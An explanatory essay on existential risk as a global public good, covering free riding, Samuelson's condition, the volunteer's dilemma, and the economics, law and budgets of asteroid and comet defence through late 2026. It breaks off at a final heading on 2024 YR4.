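# Existential risk as a public good: who benefits from preventing a catastrophe, and who pays

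## What a public good is, and why safety from catastrophe counts as one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) also lists outcomes in which people survive with their potential permanently reduced, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The term "global catastrophe" is broader and covers any event that kills a large part of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed one person in five would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors could never rebuild.

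Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of the total existential risk this century were commonly 10 to 20 per cent, though they relied heavily on subjective judgement. He thought most of that risk came from human activity, especially future technologies, and very little from asteroids or volcanoes.

Work to reduce such risks differs from most things people buy for their own safety in how many people it protects. A smoke alarm protects one household, but a government that deflects an asteroid protects everyone on Earth, including those who paid nothing towards it and those who thought it a waste of money.

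### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot exclude people who do not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the first condition, now called non-rivalry, to Paul Samuelson in 1954, and the second, non-excludability, to Richard Musgrave in 1959. A grain of rice is rivalrous, because once Bob has eaten it Sally cannot. A streetlight is neither rivalrous nor excludable. Even if Bob pays for it, he cannot stop Sally from walking home in its light.

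Some goods have only one of the two properties. Economists call a cinema screening a club good, because the audience shares the same film but the cinema can turn people away. A fish stock is a common-pool resource, because any boat can fish it but each catch leaves fewer fish for the others.

Asteroid deflection is non-excludable and non-rival: no one can restrict the benefit to people who pay for it, and protecting one more person leaves everyone else just as safe. Some other kinds of protection against catastrophe are private goods. A bunker holds a limited number of people and its owner can lock the door, so a rich person can buy a place in one without protecting anyone else. But anyone who paid to prevent the disaster itself would unavoidably protect their neighbours too.

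Many actions benefit both the person who pays for them and other people. In *Control and Eradication*, a chapter on the economics of infectious disease, Miller, Barrett and Henderson use the example of vaccination. A vaccine protects the person who gets it and the people that person would otherwise have infected. The private benefit is what the payer gains, and the social benefit is what everyone gains in total, including the payer. The payer's reason to act weakens as the gap between the two grows.

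Where the gap is wide, people can free ride, enjoying a good that others pay for while paying little or nothing themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the bill, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays for all of it, he loses 50, and Sally listens for nothing and gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money. If she pays, he gets 100 instead of 25, and if she doesn't, he gets zero instead of losing 50. Sally is in the same position, so neither pays and there is no station, although together they value it at 200. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

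### Samuelson's condition

A society that could act as one would still need to know how much of a public good to buy. For a private good the rule is familiar. Each buyer goes on buying until one more unit is worth only its price to that buyer. A unit of a public good benefits everyone at once, so the cost has to stand against all of those benefits added together. Samuelson's condition, in words, is to keep paying until the benefits of one more unit, summed over everyone, equal its cost:

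b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

Here b₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first person, b₂ is what it is worth to the second, and so on for all n people, while c is what that unit costs. Stopping spending while the left side is still larger than the right is underinvestment, because another dollar would have brought more than a dollar of benefit.

Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl and the American Howard Bowen had both seen before Samuelson's 1954 paper that the individual benefits of a public good must add up to its cost. Samuelson made clear that the right amount of the good can also depend on who holds the money. Bergstrom illustrates this with a couple, Claude and Dorothy, who share a fixed wealth and differ in how much they care about a public good. Their tastes stay the same throughout, but the share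 of their wealth they should spend on the good changes with how the private income is divided. It is three fifths if they have equal private incomes, two thirds if Claude, who cares more about the good, holds nearly all the private income, and half if Dorothy does.

This matters for protection against catastrophe because economists usually measure the benefit by what people would pay, and poor people can pay less. The standard measure, the value of a statistical life, takes what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death and scales it up to one expected death avoided. Suppose that each of 1,000 people would pay 1,000 dollars to eliminate a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay 1 million dollars to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is 1 million dollars. US policy uses a figure of about 10 million dollars. Despite its name, the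 measure does not put a price on any particular person's life, and it becomes unreliable for large risks because people cannot pay more than they own.

### A defence that costs 10 dollars a head

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and a defence that would remove the risk completely costs 80 billion dollars, or 10 dollars per person. If the value of a statistical life averages 1 million dollars worldwide, well below the US figure because most people are much poorer than Americans, then removing the risk is worth 1,000 dollars to the average person. That adds up to 8 trillion dollars for everyone, a hundred times the cost. The defence would still break even if the chance of catastrophe were only 1 in 100,000.

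Suppose first that protection rises in proportion to spending, so that half the money removes half the risk. Then every dollar, including the last, brings 100 dollars of benefit, and by Samuelson's condition the world should buy the whole defence.

One person's 10 dollars covers only one 8-billionth of the cost and removes only one 8-billionth of the risk. Since removing the whole risk is worth 1,000 dollars to that person, their contribution brings them a benefit worth one 8-millionth of a dollar. Someone who counts only the private benefit therefore keeps the money. If everyone does the same, each person saves 10 dollars but goes without protection worth 1,000 dollars to them.

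That conclusion assumes that people care only about themselves. The same 10 dollars bring 1,000 dollars of benefit to humanity as a whole, so a person who valued a stranger's dollar at even slightly more than a hundredth of his own would pay. A fairly small concern for others is therefore enough to make the prediction of free riding fail, at least when the good is this cheap and the payer believes the numbers.

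However, many defences do not provide protection in proportion to the money spent on them. A spacecraft that is nine tenths finished cannot deflect an asteroid. Macmillan's *Public Goods and the Tragedy of the Commons*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a person deciding whether to spend 100 dollars on asteroid deflection or on a pair of jeans. Whether the asteroid hits depends on whether enough other people pay, so this person's contribution makes no difference, but they get the jeans only if they buy them.

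The exception is the person whose payment completes the sum. If everyone else has put in 10 dollars and the fund is exactly 10 dollars short, the last payment buys that person 1,000 dollars' worth of safety, so even someone completely selfish would make it. An all-or-nothing defence therefore has two stable outcomes, while the proportional defence had only a bad one. In the first, nobody pays because nobody expects the others to. In the second, everyone pays because each person is sure that all the others will pay exactly their share and that the fund has no surplus to cover a missing payment.

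Paying 10 dollars toward a 1,000-dollar benefit is worthwhile for a person if the chance that their payment decides the outcome is better than 1 in 100. A chance that high is easy to imagine in a group of five, but not among 8 billion strangers, where a few extra donors would make any one person's money unnecessary and a few refusals would make it useless. A promise to return the money if the total falls short removes the fear of wasting it, but people can still hope that somebody else will fill the gap.

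A government can make people within its borders pay for a public good by taxing them, which is how most countries fund their armies. No government can tax the whole world, so the potential payers for protection against a global threat are mostly states. There are roughly 200 states at most, and some are very large.

### How contributions combine

The harm from free riding depends on how separate contributions combine into protection. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally just added contributions up, and that many important goods do not work that way. If three countries put in 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the world gets 16 units of a good that depends on total effort, but only 2 units of one that depends on the smallest effort, or weakest link. If the good depends on the largest effort, which Hirshleifer called the best shot, the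 world gets 9 units and the two smaller efforts add nothing.

The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) explains that cuts in greenhouse gases are a total-effort good, because one country's cuts are not enough if the others go on polluting. Asteroid deflection is a single-best-effort good, since one successful interception protects everybody. Barrett's *Why cooperate?*, a book on global public goods, uses similar categories for states and adds mutual restraint, for goods that states supply by agreeing on what not to do. Giving up a dangerous line of research is an example. Bostrom noted in 2013 that this may require every state to take part, since a single defector could cancel the benefit. Restraint may require no public spending, but each state gives up whatever it could have gained by going ahead.

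Hirshleifer concluded that underinvestment is milder for weakest-link goods, and worse for best-shot goods, than for goods that depend on total effort. A country that slacks off on a weakest-link good lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it can't free-ride on the others. With a best-shot good, one country's effort is enough, so each can hope that another will make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three kinds of game, moving in sequence, and found strong support for the predicted pattern.

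This result is less gloomy for asteroids than it sounds. The Richmond Fed also argues the opposite, that a rich country has a great deal to lose from an impact and can afford to act on its own, which no country can do about the climate. Both points can be right. When protection comes from a single best effort, it depends on whether one party gains enough to cover the entire cost and is willing to pay it while others contribute nothing.

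Weakest-link goods pose their own problem. Miller and colleagues describe the last country where a disease still circulates, which bears the cost of eliminating it at home but gets only a fraction of what the world saves. That country may reasonably decline to act, or it may lack the doctors and money. The countries that gain most then have to pay it or help it.

Smallpox eradication is the best-known success of this type. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* puts the cost of the main campaign, from 1967 to 1979, at about 23 million dollars a year. Countries where the disease was still endemic paid some 200 million dollars in total, and international donors paid 98 million. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper on what malaria programmes can learn from the campaign, D. A. Henderson, who led it at the World Health Organization (WHO), said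 that most endemic countries spent little more than they already had on controlling the disease. The benefits came to about 1.4 billion dollars a year, and the United States, the largest donor, recovers its whole contribution every 26 days. Even so, money was short throughout the early years, when the WHO was spending about half a million dollars a year. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, argues that free riding should not have been a problem in theory, but that the effort very nearly failed. Part of the trouble was doubt about eradication, because a parallel campaign against malaria was going badly and poor reporting of smallpox cases hid what progress there was.

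### Bostrom's claim, and the people not yet born

Bostrom's 2002 paper says that reductions in existential risk are global public goods, so the market may supply too little of them. His 2013 paper explains that such safety is non-excludable and non-rivalrous, and that whoever produces it, even a large nation, can capture only a small portion of its value. This is a good reason to expect markets to supply too little safety, but a weaker reason to expect the same of large countries. A small portion of an enormous benefit may still be more than the cost, so a large country might pay alone.

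Bostrom adds that while most global public goods benefit the world's present population, existential safety also benefits every later generation. Even a world government acting for everyone alive would therefore capture only a small fraction of the total benefit.

Future people count as beneficiaries because extinction would prevent them from being born, whereas even a terrible war or plague leaves survivors who have children. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Parfit believed most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, since only the second would end human history.

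If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives of normal length, more than a million for every person alive today. In the 80-billion-dollar example, removing a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction saves 8 million present lives on average and, by this estimate, 10 trillion future ones. The 10 trillion figure is based on how many people could live and is not a forecast. If something else caused human extinction a century later, the defence would have protected far fewer people.

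Whether possible people should count this much is a moral question. Bostrom says openly that he assumes the value of lives adds up, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Someone who thinks that a person who never exists has lost nothing will reject the 10 trillion figure. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Bostrom cites, has argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, so long as it is not too soon. Discounting future benefits also shrinks the total, and Bostrom allowed for this in 2002 by making the size of the extra harm depend on how much one discounts them.

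Anyone who counts future people has to add their benefits to the left side of Samuelson's equation, where they could easily outweigh the benefits to everyone now living. Future people contribute nothing to the fund, though Bostrom supposes they would gladly pay the present generation astronomical sums for a little more effort if they could send the money back.

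## A large comet on its way: who would pay to stop it

Economists have made two arguments about objects from space that seem to contradict each other. In a Macmillan textbook chapter, Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok contrast asteroid deflection with a pair of jeans and conclude that people will probably never be able to buy deflection in a market. They mean the example seriously. In *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009), a post on their blog Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok wrote that a large impact would kill billions. He said this makes a person's lifetime risk of dying in one about the same as the risk of dying in an airliner crash, yet people spend far less on avoiding it.

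Scott Barrett, the economist who classed asteroid deflection as a single-best-effort good, is much more hopeful. In a commentary for Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, he imagines that a massive asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly make humans extinct. Engineers know several ways to change its orbit. He thinks someone would certainly pay for the work, because a single country would find it worthwhile to cover the whole bill without international cooperation. In his view, the only limit would be technical feasibility.

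Both arguments can be correct, because Cowen and Tabarrok write about individuals with 100 dollars to spend, while Barrett writes about governments that can tax millions of people.

### What a large country gains

The defence in the earlier example costs 80 billion dollars and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies. The United States has about 340 million people, and the US government values a statistical life at about 10 million dollars. Removing the risk is therefore worth 10,000 dollars to the average American and 3.4 trillion dollars to the country. The United States could pay the full cost, with other countries contributing nothing, and still receive benefits worth more than 40 times what it spent. It would break even if the chance of catastrophe were about 1 in 42,500.

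In a country of 5 million people who value a statistical life at 5 million dollars, removing the risk is worth 5,000 dollars to each person, or 25 billion dollars in total. Paying the whole bill would cost 16,000 dollars per person, more than three times the benefit, so the country would not pay alone.

An equal share of the bill is 235 dollars per American. An American who gave that much voluntarily would gain almost no safety from it, but one voting on a 235-dollar tax for everybody is choosing between paying it and living with the full risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that people who vote on whether everyone must pay cannot free ride, and need not worry that others will.

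Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group "privileged" if a member would gain more from a public good than it would cost to provide it alone. Wikisum's *Olson*, graduate students' notes on the book, contrasts this with a "latent" group, in which any member could withhold a contribution without noticeable effect. The world's 8 billion people are a latent group, but its 200 or so states are a privileged one.

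Other states besides the United States could also pay alone. At 5 million dollars a life, any country with more than 16 million people would gain more than 80 billion dollars from the defence. In Barrett's example, where the collision is certain, even the country of 5 million has a strong reason to act, because all its people would otherwise die. Spread over 25 years, 80 billion dollars comes to 640 dollars per person per year, which a rich country of that size could raise.

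### When several countries could pay

If a group has only one rich member, that member is the obvious one to pay, but if it has several, each would prefer that another paid. Jonathan Anomaly, who reviewed Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, warns that state leaders would rather push the cost onto other countries that can afford it, so the world will tend to get too little of even those goods that one country could supply alone.

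Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, turned this kind of situation into a game. In his example, retold by Archetti (2009) in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, a group of prisoners each face ten years in jail unless at least one confesses. If one does, that prisoner serves one year and the others go free. Each prisoner would rather serve one year than ten, but would much prefer somebody else to confess. In the prisoner's dilemma of Bob, Sally and the radio station, each person does best to keep their money whatever the other does, but a prisoner in Diekmann's game does best to confess if nobody else will and to stay silent if somebody will.

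Suppose that n identical countries face such a choice. Protection is worth b to each country, and paying for it costs c. A country that pays ends up with b − c, whatever the others do. A country that waits gets b for nothing unless the n − 1 others all wait too. If each country independently waits with probability q, waiting is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

In a stable outcome where every country behaves alike, paying and waiting must be worth the same. If paying were better, every country would pay, and each would then wish it had waited. If waiting were better, none would pay, and each would then wish it had. Setting the two equal gives

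b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is the chance that all n countries wait, which is q multiplied by itself n times:

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the cost is a tenth of what each country gains, so that c/b = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Countries able to pay | Chance that any one of them waits | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
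| 5 | 56% | 6% |
| 10 | 77% | 8% |
| 50 | 95% | 10% |

Adding countries makes failure more likely, because each new country that could pay gives the others another reason to wait. The chance of failure rises towards c/b but never passes it. On average, each country ends up as well off as if it had paid, so none gains from waiting.

The chance of failure cannot exceed c/b, the ratio of cost to benefit, so higher stakes make failure less likely. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* concludes more generally that a public good is more likely to be produced when failure would do more damage. If ten countries each gained as much as the United States from the 80-billion-dollar defence, the chance that they would all wait is about 1.6 per cent. If the collision were certain, the same formula would give a chance of about 1 in 140,000, but that estimate relies on the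 value of a statistical life, which is a poor guide to what people would pay to escape certain death.

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports a large laboratory experiment in which groups of between 3 and about 100 people played this game once. Their behavior differed somewhat from the formula's predictions. A higher cost reduced willingness to volunteer only in the smallest groups. In theory, willingness should also fall as groups grow, but it did not consistently do so.

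The model fits governments even less well. The formula is for players who choose once, without talking or seeing what the others do. Governments can talk, and because a large spacecraft takes time to build, each would soon notice if no other country had started. Archetti points out that a group escapes the dilemma if its members settle in advance whose turn it is. Florida scrub jays do this when they take turns watching for predators. If acting costs some members less than others, the one with the lowest cost tends to volunteer first. For asteroids, that is probably the United States. The Aerospace Corporation (2018), an American space research organisation, considers it realistic for the country to deal with a threat alone because of its technology.

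Countries also have a forum for planning a response. *Planetary Defence*, a chapter of Byers and Boley's 2023 book on space law, describes the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which 18 space agencies, including those of the United States, Russia and China, plan possible missions. The group can only propose missions, and governments would have to decide on them. No agreement settles who would contribute what in an emergency, so governments would have to negotiate this while the object approached.

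Time spent bargaining makes an asteroid harder to deflect. According to a rule of thumb from Byers and Boley, shifting an object's closest approach by one Earth radius takes a change in speed of about 3.5 centimetres per second divided by the number of years left. That is 1.4 millimetres per second with 25 years left, and 25 times as much with one year left. But governments have a reason to wait besides the hope that someone else will pay. The Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense*, which draws on a 2017 exercise, notes that an early mission is more likely to be a response to a false alarm, while a late one costs more and makes failure more serious.

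Barrett is probably right about the case he describes. With 25 years' warning, the volunteer's dilemma looks more likely to cause haggling and delay than to leave the Earth undefended.

### A comet gives much less warning

In Barrett's example, everyone knows 25 years ahead that the asteroid will hit. In a study of climate treaties, Barrett (2013) found that treaties can easily coordinate countries to avoid a catastrophe if the countries know for certain what would trigger it and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. When the net benefit is lower, treaties typically fail.

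Large comets can arrive with little warning. Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, and many take far longer, so astronomers have never seen most of them before. A comet's core is very dark and hard to detect when it is far from the Sun. Byers and Boley note that the comet visible to the naked eye in July 2020 had been discovered only four months earlier. They add that comets tend to be larger and faster than asteroids and more likely to break up, which makes their paths harder to predict and the comets much harder to deflect. Comets also pass the Earth much less often than asteroids do.

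The philosopher Joel Marks has argued for years that planetary defence neglects this threat. Marks (2022) writes in *The Worst Case* that telescopes could not detect a comet or asteroid about 10 kilometres across, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, until it was roughly as close to the Sun as Jupiter is. From there it might reach the Earth in less than a year. In *Heaven Can't Wait*, Marks (2015) cites the planetary scientist Donald Yeomans as saying that the warning time could be as short as nine months, and the astronomer Michael A'Hearn as saying that a mission would take two to four years to launch.

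Marks's best example is Comet Siding Spring, which astronomers discovered in early 2013. They first thought it was at least as big as the object that killed the dinosaurs and might hit Mars in October 2014, about 20 months after its discovery. It turned out to be smaller and missed. If a comet like the one they first described had been heading for the Earth, nobody could have built a defence in time.

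Marks does not think the situation is hopeless. He cites work by Lubin and Cohen, who argue that current technology could stop a 10-kilometre object even at short notice if people prepared ahead. The spacecraft and explosives would have to be ready before anyone had seen the comet, so somebody would have to pay for them while the threat was still unlikely.

Marks cites Jason Matheny's estimate that the chance of an extinction-size impact over the next century is one in a million. Matheny also estimated that a system to detect and deflect large objects, with imperfect reliability, would cost up to 20 billion dollars. Removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth 10 dollars to each American, by the method used for the 80-billion-dollar defence. That comes to 3.4 billion dollars for the United States as a whole, so the country would not pay 20 billion dollars for the system.

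The whole world would not pay either, if it counted only people now alive. If a statistical life is valued at the world average of 1 million dollars, each person gains one dollar and humanity gains 8 billion. Free riding cannot explain a refusal, because even if everyone signed a binding agreement to share the bill, they would get back less than half of what they paid.

Other estimates of the danger are low, so the benefit may be much smaller than Tabarrok's comparison with airliner crashes might suggest. Marks's 2015 chapter quotes a calculation by the astronomer Alan Harris that a person's lifetime odds of dying in an asteroid impact are about 1 in 700,000. Escaping that risk is worth about 14 dollars to an American.

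Matheny finds the system well worth buying because he counts future people. He assumes that 10 billion people are alive in any given year and that humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years. The system then costs 4,000 dollars per year of life saved, while US health programmes commonly value a year of life at 100,000 dollars. Nearly all of that benefit goes to people not yet born, who cannot help pay for it.

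The day before astronomers found a comet on a collision course, when money could still have bought a working defence, stopping comets was worth 3.4 billion dollars to the United States. Stopping that comet would be worth everything the country had the day after the discovery, even though, as Marks stresses, the discovery changes only what people know. The willing payer Barrett describes therefore appears only when it may be too late to build a defence.

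Marks concludes that governments should prepare now, even if it costs a trillion dollars. He says people misread phrases like "once every hundred million years" as a timetable, when the next impact could come next year. He is right that impacts don't follow a schedule, but a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million already allows for an impact next year, so this point does not make preparation worth more than calculated above. His stronger argument is that extinction would also prevent countless future lives. People who give those lives substantial weight have good reason to build the defence, which would be poor value even at 20 billion dollars if future lives counted for nothing.

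Politicians may give even less weight to the future than their voters do. Byers and Boley observe that few political leaders plan more than four or five years ahead, which makes a rare event like an impact a low priority. In *Collective Action Problems in Planetary Defense*, Iwry finds that many nations say they are willing to work together against such threats, but few have committed to any policy.

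### Who may deflect it, and how

Paying for a deflection is different from having permission to carry it out. Deflecting an object moves its predicted point of impact across the Earth's surface until the object misses the Earth. If the push is too weak, the object still hits, but somewhere else. In *To Deflect Killer Asteroids, Humanity Must Work Together*, a Space.com article, the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart discusses an asteroid heading for the North Atlantic. Russia or China might want to push it west, away from themselves, while the United States and Canada might want to push it east. In Marks's example, an American mission moves the impact point from the United States towards Moscow, and Russia might threaten to stop the mission by force.

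These quarrels matter most for objects that could destroy a city or a region. A 10-kilometre comet would threaten everyone wherever it landed, so no country would gain by pushing it towards a neighbour, and all would want the strongest push available.

A distant country also has less reason to pay to stop a smaller object. An asteroid that would destroy one poor country's capital might kill no Americans. Byers and Boley expect countries with space programmes to help anyway, because an impact could disrupt food supplies, trade and migration far away, the mission would let them test their methods, and their own voters would not accept leaving millions of people to die.

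A country that volunteers to deflect the comet would take on legal risk as well as the cost of the mission, while countries that did nothing would bear neither. Under a 1972 convention, a state is liable for any damage on Earth caused by an object it launches into space, even if the state was not at fault. Byers and Boley think this could apply to a failed deflection that moved an impact from one country to another. The state could plead that it had no other way to protect itself, but it would still have to pay compensation. The United Nations Security Council could waive the liability, unless one of its five permanent members vetoed the waiver.

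The law is strictest about nuclear explosives, which Marks writes are the only mature technology that could deflect or destroy an extinction-size object. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which binds the United States and Russia, forbids nuclear explosions in space for any purpose. A government that saw a giant comet coming would surely break the treaty, so the law is a bigger obstacle to preparing early than to acting in an emergency. Marks wants nuclear devices that are either ready to launch or already in position. The international lawyer James Green, whose work Byers and Boley discuss, reads a separate treaty of 1967 as allowing countries to launch a nuclear device from Earth at an asteroid but not to station one in space beforehand.

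At the 2019 Planetary Defense Conference, experts played out eight years of preparation for a fictional asteroid heading for Denver. In the exercise, five space agencies together built and launched six spacecraft to ram it. Three of them reached the asteroid, but one collision broke off a fragment about 60 metres across, which stayed on course for Earth and destroyed New York City. A nuclear device might have stopped the fragment, but the players had failed to agree in time on sending one, even as a backup. The agencies had shared the work, so the problem was disagreement over the method rather than free riding.

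Other countries may also fear the defence itself. Marks quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, who warned that any technique able to push a large object away from the Earth could do great damage much sooner. Someone could use it to steer an object towards the Earth. Keeping nuclear explosives ready for comets could also lead to war, by accident or on purpose. The system removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per century, so it would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of an equally deadly war by more than that.

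Marks replies that waiting for a safer technology is no use, because anything powerful enough to stop a comet could also serve as a weapon. If so, delay will not remove the danger of misuse, but that does not make the comet the larger risk. He mentions a proposal by the political scientist Daniel Deudney to put the equipment under the joint control of a group of countries with space programmes, so that no government could use it alone. That would make misuse less likely, but it would also complicate Barrett's example, in which one country pays, decides and acts without asking anybody.

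### Is existential risk a tragedy of the commons?

People often call existential risk a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by overusing a shared resource until it collapses. Some object that the comparison fails because whoever pays to prevent a catastrophe also gains hugely. A fisherman who leaves fish in the sea loses income, and the stock still collapses if the other boats keep fishing, whereas a country that stops a comet saves its own people even if every other country does nothing.

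The objection is correct for the United States and a comet that everyone can see coming. It is wrong for a single person, because his 235 dollars would barely change the chance of survival. A person's private gain is also limited. Someone who cares only about himself would pay to prevent an extinction only to save his own life, as he would to prevent a fatal car crash. The deaths of 8 billion other people would not increase the amount he would pay.

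The word "commons" also fits poorly because safety from a comet, unlike a fish stock, is not rivalrous, meaning that one person's share leaves no less for others. The comparison works better where people create the danger themselves. If the world can tolerate only so much dangerous research, each laboratory that does some leaves less room for the others, and a laboratory that holds back gives up the benefits while its rivals continue.

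Even a country that gains enough to pay for a defence alone will buy too little protection. Suppose the United States has bought the 80-billion-dollar defence, and engineers then find that it might fail. A backup spacecraft would cost another 10 billion dollars and remove a remaining 1-in-500,000 chance of extinction. The backup is worth 16 billion dollars to humanity as a whole but only 6.8 billion to Americans, so the United States would not buy it alone. Other countries would together have to contribute at least 3.2 billion dollars before the United States had reason to pay the rest.

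## What the world spends on asteroid defence

The United States pays for most of the world's asteroid defence, and Europe pays for most of the rest. The economist Judith Chevalier judges that other countries spend nothing meaningful. This fits Barrett's prediction that one large country would pay alone, although he had in mind a collision that everyone could see coming. Americans now spend about a dollar each per year on defence against asteroids that nobody has found yet, up from about a cent in 2009.

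### A mandate without money

In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find, by 2020, at least 90 per cent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's. A 140-metre object could devastate a region but would not end civilisation.

Congress set aside no money for the search. For years it ran on less than 4 million dollars annually, less than NASA headquarters spent on staff travel, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), a history by the policy chief of the Planetary Society, an American space advocacy group.

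| Fiscal year | NASA planetary defence, millions of dollars | Main reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | Time on ground telescopes |
| 2012 | 20.4 | Plans to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | 40.5 | Plan to tow an asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | 157 | DART, a deflection test |
| 2024 | 296.7 | NEO Surveyor, a space telescope |
| 2028 (plan) | 81.0 | End of spending on building NEO Surveyor |

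The figures up to 2019 come from Dreier and the last two from NASA (2025). Dreier observes that the arguments for the search were the same in 2010 as in 2005, so he explains the growth through politics. When the Obama administration cancelled a return to the Moon and decided to send astronauts to an asteroid, NASA needed to find asteroids worth visiting. Congress funded DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thinks Congress did so because the Maryland laboratory that would run the mission had no other planetary mission lined up.

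Frightening events had more influence on the law than on the budget. Dreier (2023) traces the American policies to two asteroids that came close to the Earth and to the comet that struck Jupiter in 1994. But the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people, came too late to affect the budget request that doubled spending the next year. Asteroid defence, a public good, got its money when astronauts, engineers and a congressional delegation stood to gain something for themselves.

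NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, found only one full-time civil servant overseeing the office. The office belongs to a part of NASA that mostly picks missions based on what scientists will learn from them, and the auditors concluded that this had put planetary defence at a disadvantage. Free riding between countries cannot explain that part of the shortfall, and neither can public indifference, since 6 in 10 Americans told the Pew Research Center that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

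By April 2025 astronomers had found about 45 per cent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger. Congress had wanted 90 per cent found by 2020. NASA expects NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, to help reach that target within 10 to 12 years of its launch. The launch is due by June 2028, so the target would be met about 20 years late.

### Missions and budgets in late 2026

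DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, was the first attempt to move an asteroid. In September 2022 NASA crashed the spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that circles a larger one. The impact cut the time each orbit takes by 33 minutes, far more than NASA had predicted. To use the method on a dangerous asteroid, engineers need to know why the push was so strong, and to work that out they need to know the mass and structure of Dimorphos.

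The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to find out, and it reached Dimorphos in November 2026. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that DART flattened one side of the asteroid into a crater as wide as the asteroid itself and left it tumbling. Hundreds of boulders now orbit the pair, each only a few metres across, much smaller than the 60-metre fragment that destroyed New York in the 2019 exercise. In January 2027 Hera is due to release two small satellites, one of which will use radar to study the inside of an asteroid, according to ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026).

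Europe paid about 398 million dollars for Hera, which inspects the crater made by NASA's DART mission. The budget plans that Dreier tabulated in 2019 gave DART less, about 314 million. Germany contributed about 130 million euros, or 37 per cent of Hera's funding, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026).

Japan supplied one of Hera's cameras. Flash.gr's *Αποστολή Hera* reports that Japan is also developing a mission with ESA, called Ramses, to study the asteroid Apophis when it passes safely about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth in April 2029. China is preparing a deflection test like DART, according to Popular Science's *It’s not sci-fi*.

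Most US spending on asteroid defence now goes to NEO Surveyor. Congress gave the telescope 300 million dollars for fiscal year 2026, about 34 million more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. If the rest of the programme got the 38 million dollars requested for it, planetary defence received about 338 million in all, or 1.4 per cent of NASA's budget. The White House had proposed cutting NASA's science budget almost in half that year but keeping planetary defence funding roughly level.

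Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026, Smith (2026) reports in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. A House committee had approved at least $283.7 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. Engineers were still building the telescope in October, when NASA (2026) announced progress on its sunshade. The project has lost leaders and hardware staff to layoffs at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages it, according to NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon*.

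The planned drop to 81 million dollars in 2028 is partly the normal fall in spending after an agency finishes building something expensive. But NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* points out that NASA has no later mission planned to find or deflect asteroids. NASA also doesn't keep a spacecraft ready for an emergency. Nancy Chabot, who led the DART mission, said in early 2026 that there was no other DART "just lying around". Artvoice's *Asteroids Aren’t New — But NASA’s Budget Crisis Is* (2026) interprets her remark as an appeal for funding.

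### The alarm over 2024 YR4

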